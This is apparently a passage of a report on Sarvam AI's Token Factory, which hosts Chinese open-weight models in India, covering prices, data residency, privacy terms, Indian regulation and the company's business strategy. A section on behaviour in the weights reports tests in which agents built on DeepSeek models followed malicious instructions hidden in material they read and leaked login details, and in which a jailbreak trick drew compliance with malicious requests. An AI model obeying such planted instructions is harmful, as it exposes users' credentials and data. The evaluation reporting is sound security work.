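| The law firm's request, contracts reused | ₹0.13 | ₹0.89 | 14% |
| The law firm's request, nothing reused | ₹1.10 | ₹3.43 | 32% |
| 1,000 turns of a phone call, nothing reused | ₹39 | ₹131 | 30% |

The last row uses the phone traffic that Nvidia assumed for Sarvam 30B, with 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens per request. The table assumes both models split the text into the same number of tokens. If Gemini needs more tokens for Hindi or Tamil, Sarvam's price advantage in those languages is larger than the table shows. Google also lists a charge of $1 per million tokens per hour for storing cached prompts. Where that charge applies, keeping the law firm's contracts cached for an hour adds ₹9.40, far more than the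 request itself costs.

Google's older Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is closer to Sarvam on price. It costs $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). Sarvam's blended price is about 26% of that model's.

The same document helps show that Sarvam's price comparison at Epoch in July was fair, except that it wrongly called the prices "blended". Sarvam compared its own output price with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both figures are output prices, according to Google DeepMind for the first and modelcompare.dev for the second.

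The November claim depends on a price that Sarvam guarantees only until the end of December. If Sarvam 105B goes back to ₹15 for input and ₹60 for output in January, its blended price will be about a third of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's.

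## Where the models run, and what hosting in India changes

Token Factory runs on GPU clusters in India, according to a Business Standard report based on the company's description. Sarvam does not appear to have named the data centres, their owners or their cities. Customers that need these details, as many banks do, have to ask Sarvam for them.

### Chips and data centres

The known chips are Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells, including the roughly 2,000 Blackwells that Dhruvaraj reported. A server with eight Blackwells draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 2,000 of the chips need up to roughly 3.6 megawatts before cooling and could all fit in one large data centre.

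Yotta, where Sarvam trained its two large models, is the obvious candidate to host Token Factory. Nvidia reports that Sarvam plans to keep expanding with Nvidia's cloud partners, "including Yotta". The GPUs Yotta describes in its announcement about Sarvam's training are in Mumbai and in Greater Noida, near Delhi. None of this establishes that Yotta hosts Token Factory, because a company can rent machines for training and serving from different suppliers.

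NVIDIA says that E2E Networks, another Indian cloud company, is building a Blackwell cluster in a Chennai data centre owned by the engineering group Larsen & Toubro (L&T). There is no public evidence that Sarvam is renting there too, although it could be.

Sarvam also plans new data centres with two state governments. In Tamil Nadu, it is working with the state and IIT Madras on a research park with a 20-megawatt data centre, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI partners with Odisha and Tamil Nadu* (2026). Twenty megawatts would power four or five times as many Blackwells as Sarvam reportedly has. The partners announced the park only in February 2026, so it is unlikely to be running Token Factory, which was already in beta in July.

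Pratyush Kumar says India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. Sarvam's reported supply of 2,000 chips could meet only part of that demand. To process even one trillion tokens a day, each chip would have to handle about 5,800 a second around the clock. That is possible in principle, since the developers of SGLang reported about 6,500 input tokens a second per H100 for a DeepSeek model in 2025, and Blackwells are faster. But output is slower than input, and demand falls at night, so the chips would not run at full load all day.

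### Do subsidised GPUs serve paying customers?

Sarvam's Kumar calls the GPUs behind the service "privately procured, without any government support", according to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). On 25 November S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said the government saw no misuse of its support. He based this partly on "what Sarvam has told us", so his statement is not independent confirmation. Neither Sarvam nor the ministry appears to have published a contract, an audit or usage records that would show whether the service used government support.

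Counting machines would not be enough to check whether GPUs were privately procured, because the cloud companies that supply subsidised GPU time can sell other hours to anyone. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that suppliers in the IndiaAI Mission may sell those hours abroad. A subsidised GPU and a privately rented one can therefore be in the same rack, or be the same GPU in different months. "Privately procured" can also mean either bought or rented.

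The original grant of GPUs was for six months, but Krishnan said the government is still supporting Sarvam's work on its trillion-parameter model, so the company probably has both subsidised and private capacity. An auditor would need records of which jobs ran where. Finding a subsidised GPU producing answers would not be enough, because reinforcement learning also requires a model to answer questions millions of times.

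Kumar's statement is still plausible, because Sarvam raised far more money in 2026 than it would cost to rent 2,000 Blackwells for a year. Even if every GPU behind the service is private, the 105B model it offers still benefits from public money, since Sarvam trained it on the subsidised machines.

### Where a prompt goes

Suppose the law firm sends its contracts to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 on Token Factory. The firm's program encrypts the text and sends it to Sarvam, which processes it on a GPU in India. DeepSeek receives nothing, because Sarvam's copy of the weights is only a set of numbers and cannot open a connection to its developer.

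If the firm uses DeepSeek's own API instead, DeepSeek receives the contracts. The company said in its 2025 privacy policy that it stores personal data in China and may use what people type to improve its models. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations there to assist state intelligence work.

Any host outside China keeps the contracts away from DeepSeek, and an Indian host also keeps them in India. American cloud companies have data centres in India too, and in 2025 Amazon offered DeepSeek-V3.1 from its Mumbai region. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever it is stored.

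| Route to a DeepSeek model | Who receives the prompt | Where the model runs | Whose authorities have the most direct power over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Factory | Sarvam | India | India's |
| DeepSeek's own API | DeepSeek | Under DeepSeek's control, with personal data stored in China | China's |
| An American host in the US | The host | US | America's |
| An American cloud company's Indian region | The cloud company | India | India's and America's |

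Token Factory may be closer to the last row than it appears. Sarvam AI's security page, the *Trust Center*, lists Microsoft Azure's firewall and monitoring tools among the company's controls, so some of Sarvam's systems run on Microsoft's cloud. The list covers the whole company, so it doesn't show whether Token Factory's prompts pass through those systems. A customer worried about American access would need to ask Sarvam.

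Sarvam controls only its own part of the route, so the text can also leave India before or after it reaches the model. If the law firm runs its document software on a server in Singapore, the contracts are already abroad. If the firm reaches Sarvam through a foreign router, the contracts pass through that router too. A model with tools can trigger a web search by the customer's program, and the search may contain a client's name.

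Shorter distances also make the service a little faster. A message from Mumbai to the eastern United States and back takes about 200 milliseconds, compared with perhaps 20 or 30 between two Indian cities. The law firm won't notice the difference in a summary that takes 25 seconds to write. But a voice agent that has to start speaking within a second saves almost a fifth of that second, and an agent that makes fifty calls in a row saves eight or nine seconds.

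### What Sarvam may keep

Although the API doesn't store conversations from one request to the next, Sarvam may keep the text. Under Sarvam AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days after the user last opens them, unless the user changes this period. It keeps technical logs, such as records of API calls, for a year.

Sarvam also uses prompts and answers to train its models unless the user opts out in the account settings or by email. This rule appears in the policy under the heading "Default Policy: Opt-In", although it is an opt-out rule. Opting out doesn't undo training that has already happened.

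These rules don't apply to content that Sarvam processes for "business offerings, such as our enterprise accounts". Separate customer agreements cover that content. Under Sarvam AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), any company that accepts the terms counts as a customer. When a customer sends personal data for processing, Sarvam acts as its processor, which means it handles the data on the customer's behalf under an additional agreement.

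A large bank can therefore check its signed contract, but it is less clear which rules apply to a three-person company that created an API key with a credit card. Under the terms, it is a customer like the bank, but the privacy policy covers the developer platform it uses. Sarvam says in its Trust Center that it never uses customer data "to train models for other customers", which doesn't fit well with a policy of training on prompts by default. The small company would be wise to opt out before it sends anything confidential.

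Sarvam is also inconsistent about where it keeps data. In its Trust Center, it promises "complete data residency in India" and says it doesn't move data across borders unless the customer asks. But its terms let it transfer information to other countries where it or its service providers operate. Both documents cover the whole company, not just Token Factory, and the transfers might involve only billing or support data. A signed agreement overrides the general terms, so a customer that must keep its prompts in India should have that promise written into one.

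The cache creates a smaller risk. If a host lets customers share stored prompts, one customer can send a guess and time the reply. An unusually fast reply suggests that someone else has sent the same text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu and colleagues used statistical tests and found sharing between users at seven API providers, including OpenAI. Sarvam says it isolates customers from one another, but its description doesn't mention the prompt cache. The law firm's contracts are too long to guess, but a short form with only one unknown number would be easier.

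### The Indian rules

India has no general law that requires companies to keep personal data in the country. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers abroad except to countries that the government restricts. Under rules from November 2025, the government can also stop "significant data fiduciaries", organizations that handle the most data or the most sensitive data, from sending specified kinds of data out of India. Most duties under the act take effect in May 2027, according to the timetable published with those rules.

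The stricter requirements are in rules for particular industries, which the act leaves in place.

- Payments: the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies since 2018 to store full transaction data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within a day.
- Banking: under the Reserve Bank's 2023 rules on outsourced IT, a bank remains responsible for what its supplier does, and its contract must let the bank and the regulator inspect the supplier.
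- Securities: the market regulator SEBI's 2023 framework for cloud services requires brokers, funds and exchanges to keep their data in India, in data centres that the IT ministry has approved and audited.
- Security logs: CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, has required companies since 2022 to keep 180 days of logs in India.

A payment company that wants to use a model to explain failed transactions has a strong reason to choose an Indian host. It could use a foreign host and delete everything within a day, but it would have to prove that the host had deleted its logs and caches too.

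Besides knowing that the models run in India, a stockbroker needs to know which data centre Sarvam uses and whether the ministry has approved it. Sarvam describes itself as "aligned" with the ministry's cloud guidelines, which is a weaker claim than approval of a particular site. It uses the same word for the Reserve Bank's framework on responsible AI. Outside auditors issued its ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II certificates for general information security, which makes them better evidence, but they don't show whether the ministry has approved the data centre.

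Sarvam's statements about its compliance with the data protection act (DPDP) also differ. In July it listed compliance as "in progress" in its Trust Center, but by November it described its platform as "DPDP compliant" on its homepage. It may have finished the work in between.

In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. Krishnan says that government departments now use open-weight models internally because then "the data does not leak out of the country". The government may also ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). A contractor under such a policy might be able to use Sarvam 105B on Token Factory but not Kimi,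 although both run in India.

### Behaviour in the weights

A Chinese chatbot may avoid a subject because software around the model blocks the question or deletes the answer. Another host can leave that software out. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse or to give the official position. That training is in the weights, so it still affects the model's answers when the model is hosted in India.

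The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested this in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It downloaded three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and ran them on its own servers, as Sarvam does with later versions. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

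CAISI found larger differences in security. It gave agents ordinary tasks but hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, some sent out the user's login details. Indian hosting would not prevent such a leak, because the customer's own program sends the data. When testers used a common trick to get round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

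CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which wants other countries to buy American AI, so a second source is useful. The American security company CrowdStrike also ran DeepSeek-R1 from its weights in 2025. It requested programs for 50 kinds of task, varying the description of who would use them, and sent each model about 30,000 requests. Serious security faults appeared in 19% of R1's programs when the request had no politically sensitive detail, and in 27% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike thought the faults might be a side effect of political training, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended them.

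Both tests are more than a year old, and Token Factory offers none of the models they covered. DeepSeek may have improved its later models, and the results are weak evidence about GLM or Kimi. But they show that such behaviour can persist when a model moves to another host. Since Sarvam doesn't evaluate the models it hosts, customers have to test for themselves. The political answers hardly matter for the law firm's contracts, but an Indian school or newspaper should ask the model about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, in every language it plans to use.

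A host can retrain a model to remove refusals. The American search company Perplexity did this with R1 in February 2025, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 subjects censored in China, and published the result as R1 1776. But a host has to repeat the work for each new version, and Sarvam doesn't claim to have done it for any model in the catalogue.

### New versions and imported chips

Local copies protect customers from a sudden loss of access, because DeepSeek can't switch off the copy of its model on Sarvam's machines. Anthropic, however, can stop serving Claude to a customer. In June 2026 India asked the United States for assurances against abrupt cut-offs of advanced AI such as Claude, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

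A developer can decide not to release the weights of its next model. Alibaba has released many Qwen models as open weights, but not Qwen3-Max. If DeepSeek did the same, Sarvam could keep serving V4.1 Flash while competitors moved to newer models, but it would have to fix any faults without DeepSeek's help. Developers can also change the licence for a new model. Moonshot AI required very large commercial users of Kimi K2 to display the model's name in their products. That condition is mild, but a host could only accept it or do without the model.

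Sarvam depends on American companies for chips. Business Standard reported in October that the IndiaAI Mission's suppliers offer GPUs and similar chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect. A similar rule wouldn't prevent Sarvam from using the GPUs it already has, but it could prevent the company from adding more or replacing broken ones.

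Sarvam has an agreement to run its models on computing systems from C-DAC, a government research centre that builds India's PARAM supercomputers. The partners describe the combined system as Indian from the hardware up. C-DAC designs servers in India, but those in its recent PARAM Rudra machines use Intel processors. The agreement therefore reduces dependence on foreign hardware but doesn't end it.

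### Other hosts in India

Besides Sarvam, customers can use Yotta's Shakti Studio or E2E Networks' platform, TIR, to run open-weight models on Indian machines. On TIR, a customer can rent GPUs, load a model and get a private address for it. This suits a company that has steady traffic or has retrained a model on its own data, but the company also pays for hours when the GPUs are idle. The Blackwell cluster in Chennai is part of TIR. E2E is an approved supplier for the IndiaAI Mission, and L&T, which owns the data centre, agreed in 2024 to buy about a fifth of E2E.

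Krutrim, Ola founder Bhavish Aggarwal's AI company, put DeepSeek models on its Indian cloud in January 2025, within weeks of R1's release and almost two years before Token Factory's launch. According to Krishnan, several other start-ups have approached the ministry with services like Sarvam's.

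## Why a builder of Indian models sells other developers' models

Sarvam's revenue was ₹45.1 crore (about $4.8 million) in the financial year ending March 2026, up from ₹1.5 crore the year before, according to Dhruvaraj. The project to train its first large models cost ₹246.71 crore, more than five times that revenue, and investors value the company at roughly 300 times its yearly revenue. Sarvam needs far more income, and Token Factory is one of several products that could provide it.

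### What Sarvam sells

Samvaad, Sarvam's platform for voice agents, makes and answers phone calls for companies. SBI Life Insurance is deploying it across 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors. Those numbers cover everyone the insurer might reach, and the number who talk to a voice agent may be much smaller. The lender Tata Capital, which Sarvam also lists as a customer, uses Sarvam's technology to talk to borrowers in several languages.

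Sarvam's best-known government customer is the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. According to NVIDIA, the authority uses Sarvam's AI for voice feedback and fraud alerts. On 27 October 2026 Sarvam announced a framework with the headquarters of the Integrated Defence Staff for using AI in the army, navy and air force. Two weeks later Sarvam hired Sashikumar Sreedharan as president and chief business officer.

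Sarvam also sells the parts of these systems separately: speech recognition, synthetic voices, translation, dubbing, voice cloning and software that turns scanned pages into structured data. Indus Cowork, its assistant for office work, connects to more than 100 other programs, including Slack and Gmail, and can draft a presentation or run a daily report. Customers with strict security rules can run Sarvam's agents on machines with no internet connection.

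By August, Sarvam said it was handling more than two million conversations a day and transcribing over 500,000 hours of audio a month. It doesn't appear to have published revenue by product, so it is unclear which of these businesses earns the most. Its changelog gives a rough idea of where its engineers spend their time. Of the 20 newest entries in late November, nine concern voice agents and six the language models on Token Factory.

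Selling to companies and the government also keeps Sarvam away from the consumer market, where it is weakest. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, and Indians spent ₹112.8 crore in its app between April and June, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the whole previous year. In February Vivek Raghavan told Business Today (2026) that free AI from foreign companies amounted to "dumping", and asked the government to become an early customer of Indian alternatives.

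### Where the money is in a phone call

Token Factory and Sarvam's speech models use the same key and credits, so a bank's phone agent can combine Sarvam's speech recognition and voices with any suitable language model.

Suppose a call lasts five minutes and has ten turns, each with 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens, as in Nvidia's tests. Speech recognition costs ₹2.45 at ₹0.49 a minute. The ten replies cost ₹0.39 on Sarvam 105B Conversations or ₹0.57 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 with reasoning turned off and no input reused. Sarvam earns at least four times as much from speech recognition as from either language model, and it also charges for the synthetic voice.

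If the bank prefers DeepSeek's answers to Sarvam's, Sarvam loses very little by supplying DeepSeek. It could lose much more if the bank went to another company for the language model and started using that company's speech service too. Sarvam already promises buyers of its workplace agents that they can use their own model and change suppliers without rebuilding their workflows, so offering other developers' models fits what it was already selling.

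The shared account can also bring in speech customers, because a developer who comes for cheap DeepSeek tokens can try Sarvam's Tamil voice without opening another account. But Sarvam's speech models work with popular toolkits for voice agents, such as LiveKit and Pipecat, which also support its competitors. Sarvam publishes guides for customers who want to leave the speech companies ElevenLabs and Deepgram, and those companies could publish similar guides for leaving Sarvam.

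### Why its own model wasn't enough

Sarvam couldn't have served the market for coding agents with its own model. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the original 105B a score of 18 on its Intelligence Index in April. In August, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Kimi K3 scored 57. The index's tests may have changed in between, but the difference is too large for that to matter much to a buyer. Sarvam's model also has a context window of 128,000 tokens, while several of the Chinese models accept about a million, so a company with a large codebase to search would have gone to another host.

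Selling other developers' models can also keep Sarvam's GPUs busy. Calls to banks and insurers probably peak during the day, but Sarvam has to pay for the machines at night too. Coding agents and large batches of documents can use some of those hours, though the gain is limited because most Indian software companies work the same hours as Indian banks. American customers would use more of the night hours, and Sarvam announced an office in San Francisco in July, but American companies have less reason to want their data in India.

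A thousand DeepSeek requests can share the work of fetching DeepSeek's parameters, but they don't reduce the GPU time that a Sarvam 105B request needs, because each model's requests are batched separately. Revenue from them does help pay for the engineers, networks and software that all the models use.

### What 450 billion tokens a day could earn

Sarvam said at the launch it already served more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Pratyush Kumar has estimated that India uses a few trillion tokens a day, so this one model would account for a substantial share of the country's use.

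The income from those tokens depends mostly on how many are cached input, which costs at most a fiftieth as much as new input. The table assumes that customers pay list prices for 450 billion tokens every day of the year. It uses the law firm's request from the price comparison, with 100,000 tokens of contracts, 5,000 tokens of new material and a 2,000-token answer.

| What the tokens consist of | Yearly revenue at the launch price | Yearly revenue after the November cut |
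|---|---|---|
| Three quarters new input, one quarter output | ₹739 crore | ₹398 crore |
| The law firm's request, nothing reused | ₹435 crore | ₹243 crore |
| The law firm's request, contracts reused | ₹59 crore | ₹31 crore |

The last row is probably the closest. In July Sarvam reported ten million API calls a day across all its products. If DeepSeek alone now received that many, each call would average 45,000 tokens, which is typical of agents that resend a long history at every step. Most of that history should be cached.

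Even ₹31 crore would be more than two thirds of Sarvam's revenue in the last financial year. Actual income could be lower if large customers get discounts or some of the traffic comes from Sarvam's own products.

The GPUs cost much more than that. Renting 2,000 H100s for a year at the lowest monthly bid in the government's scheme would cost about ₹235 crore, and Sarvam's Blackwells are newer and presumably more expensive. DeepSeek doesn't need the whole fleet, especially when most of its input is cached, so these figures don't show that Sarvam loses money on it. But Sarvam wants to expand from about 2,000 Blackwells to 10,000. Renting 10,000 GPUs at the same rate would cost ₹1,175 crore a year, and Sarvam would need a lot of customers to keep them in use.

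Sarvam will also have trouble charging more. Any competent host can offer the same DeepSeek model, and although Sarvam publishes guides to help customers switch from its competitors, they can leave Sarvam just as easily. Within days of the launch, Sarvam cut the model's price by almost half, so it now has to sell nearly twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue. It may have been passing on lower costs or responding to competitors, but it has not published its margins.

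A developer who only wants cheap tokens will probably leave when another provider charges less. Sarvam has better prospects with customers who can't easily leave, such as a payment company that must keep its data in India or a bank that has built its phone service on Sarvam's voices. These customers buy the language model as part of a larger contract.

Kumar's main argument for the service was that token sales bring in revenue, while training models takes a great deal of capital. Token sales may eventually fund the training, but for now investors do. Sarvam's latest funding round had raised about $309 million (about ₹2,900 crore) by August, far more than the company could earn from DeepSeek tokens in a year under any of the assumptions in the table.

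### The objection to Chinese models

Six of the eight models listed at the launch were Chinese. Many of the people who complained online had expected something else from a company the IndiaAI Mission had chosen to build an Indian model. Faisal reports that founders and commentators thought Sarvam should do frontier research instead of hosting foreign models.

The corporate adviser Srinath Sridharan and the security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan made a more careful case a week later in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?* They accept that a company with public support must answer for the technology it was expected to develop, but they put more of the blame on the government, which in their view has picked a few champions without creating the conditions for an industry.

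The news site ThePrint analysed 304 grants of subsidised computing made up to 8 October. Sixteen grants to developers of foundation models made up 83% of the money, or ₹10.58 billion out of ₹12.75 billion. A high share for the developers is not surprising, because training a large model costs far more than a student's experiment. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%, and some researchers were granted a subsidy of as little as ₹18, which buys less than eight minutes on an H100 even at the scheme's lowest price.

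Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also question the security of inference services. They write that underground markets now sell prompts and answers taken from these services, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte, and that India has no mature standard for checking the companies that run the services. They don't accuse Sarvam of a leak, but their argument applies to Indian hosts as much as to foreign ones, because data can also be stolen from servers in India.

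The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi defends the company in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026). He argues that Sarvam has to survive long enough to build better models, and that cheap open-weight models are a practical way to earn money in the meantime. He accepts two of the objections, that public money is subsidising GPUs that mostly run Chinese models and that Chinese models raise security concerns. If Sarvam's founders are right that investors' money pays for the chips behind Token Factory, he concedes too much on the first objection.

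Some complaints about public support still apply when the GPUs are private. The subsidy also helped Sarvam build a reputation and a team, and its engineers can't work on Token Factory and a new model at the same time. But much of the work helps with both, because faster inference also speeds up reinforcement learning.

### What Sarvam and the government answered

"We haven't changed our motto," Kumar said in the interview that Business Standard carried, adding that Sarvam would continue to build models for India. On X, he wrote that the government's support gave about 20 start-ups GPU time at a 40% discount, and that Sarvam used its share to train the original 105B model, which it then released. He also argued that many Indian companies need quick responses and data that stays in the country, which global providers don't always offer, according to Kanchwala.

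His claim that the company's plans haven't changed has some support. In 2025 Kumar answered earlier criticism by pointing to Sarvam's pledge to reduce the cost of inference in India, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps* (Das, 2025) quotes him as saying that June, "We're not just a model builder". In March 2026 Sarvam told Business Today (2026) that running imported chips efficiently at scale was a gap in India. Sarvam had also used foreign weights before, building its 2025 model, Sarvam-M, on Mistral Small. But neither Kumar nor Sarvam mentioned selling Chinese models in these statements, so the public had little reason to expect it before the summer beta.

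The government defended Sarvam. Krishnan, of the IT ministry, said on 25 November that AI companies "also require a revenue model", according to Webindia123. He treated the commercial service as separate from the model development that the government supports.

### The "digital colony" speech

On 17 November, the day Sarvam announced Token Factory, Raghavan warned in a keynote that India could become "a digital colony" if it rented foreign AI instead of building its own. According to Business Standard, he described a cycle in which Indians' questions leave the country and help train foreign models, the models improve, more Indians use them, and more data leaves.

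Raghavan's position on the export of data is consistent with selling Chinese models, though critics could easily contrast his speech with a catalogue full of them. DeepSeek receives none of the prompts that Sarvam processes on its own machines, and the fee for the tokens goes to an Indian company. He told Bloomberg that otherwise Indians would pay for tokens and then "double-pay with their own data". Under its default privacy rules, Sarvam can instead use some of that data to train its own models.

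His warning about renting instead of building is harder to reconcile with the service. Sarvam can run a copy of GLM-5.3 without India gaining the ability to train a model like it. Local hosting makes the dependence on foreign models less risky, but India still needs someone to build competitive Indian models.

Selling Chinese developers' models is also hard to reconcile with Raghavan's February remarks about dumping, in which he objected to companies that spend billions on AI and then offer it for free. Chinese developers do much the same when they publish, at no charge, the weights of models that were expensive to train. Sarvam benefits as a host because it can sell these models without paying to train them, but it also has to persuade customers to choose its own Sarvam 105B over these competitors on the same list.

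Government buyers may help with that if officials adopt the preference for Indian models in critical sectors that Business Standard reported on 9 November, eight days before the launch.

### Sarvam-105B-1711

On 22 November, five days after the launch, Sarvam released new weights for its main model, called Sarvam-105B-1711. The model still has 105 billion parameters and uses about 10.3 billion of them for each token. Sarvam says the new version is better at following instructions, using tools, doing office tasks and handling Indian languages. It also released training and inference recipes, which should make it easier for others to adapt the model.

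The weights come in two formats. The compressed one stores most numbers in four bits and fits on a single workstation card. Sarvam has optimised it to run on that card together with Indus. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports that the new version has a context window of 160,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 Sarvam AI allows on its own API.

| Model | Average on eight tests of conversational agents |
|---|---|
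| Sarvam 105B, February version | 42.6 |
| Sarvam-105B-1711 | 73.9 |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | 66.3 |

The score on Sarvam's measure of Indian-language ability rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Sarvam claims that the model sets a new "Pareto frontier" in its class, meaning that no competitor it compared is both more accurate and cheaper. The figures in the table fit the claim, since Gemini scores 0.1 points higher but costs several times as much at the blended price.

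According to the description published with the weights, Sarvam ran the tests itself, and no outside body has checked the model in a bank, a call centre or a government office. Kanchwala took the comparison with Google and OpenAI from a post on X that she calls independent, but the person who posted it, though independent, was sharing Sarvam's own results.

A rise of 31 points within nine months is large, and Sarvam presumably chose tests close to its customers' work. If so, the results are useful to a company building a phone agent, but less useful to one that wants help with programming. The February version was well behind GLM-4.5-Air at repairing software, and the average for conversational agents doesn't show whether that has changed.

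The Indian-language scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. In March Sarvam reported that the original model won 90% of comparisons with other models in Indian languages. On the new test, the same model scored only 30.1. Both figures can be accurate, because they measure different things, but a customer who read only the first would have thought that the old model had little room for improvement.

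Sarvam AI still gives the 90% figure in its documentation for the new weights, along with scores of 98.6 on Math500, a mathematics test, and 49.5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. All three match the figures Sarvam AI published in July, so they almost certainly describe the old version and are not a reliable guide to the model developers now get.

Token Factory now serves only the new weights, so a company that depends on the old behaviour would have to run the original weights itself or find another host for them.

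Sarvam presents 1711 as a competitor to Google's small, inexpensive "Flash-Lite" models. 1711 is evidence that the company is still training models while it hosts others, which addresses part of the criticism, though not the objection of those who wanted Sarvam to compete with the most capable systems. Kumar promised several more models for vision, speech and small devices within two weeks, by about 6 December.

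### The trillion-parameter model

In July, Sarvam announced a model meant to compete with those systems, but it had not released the model by late November. Kumar originally estimated six months, which would mean a launch by the end of January 2027. Business Standard's report of Raghavan's speech says only that the launch will come "soon". The report adds work on biomolecules and 3D printing to the model's intended uses. Kanchwala's July headline says the model will cost five times less than global rivals, but the prices in the article are for Sarvam 105B.

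The main training run for a Sarvam model on the scale of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 would take roughly three weeks on 4,096 H100s working at 40% of their theoretical speed. Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Matching those figures would take about four times as much computation as training Sarvam 105B did. Preparing the data, running smaller experiments, recovering from failures and training the model to use tools could take much longer than the main run.

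It is unclear how much of the computing the government is paying for. Faisal reports that Sarvam's subsidised GPU access ended in March 2026, but Krishnan said on 25 November that "we are continuing to support them" on the trillion-parameter model. Sarvam may have received a second grant, or the support may take another form. Krishnan described the model as a work in progress and gave no release date.
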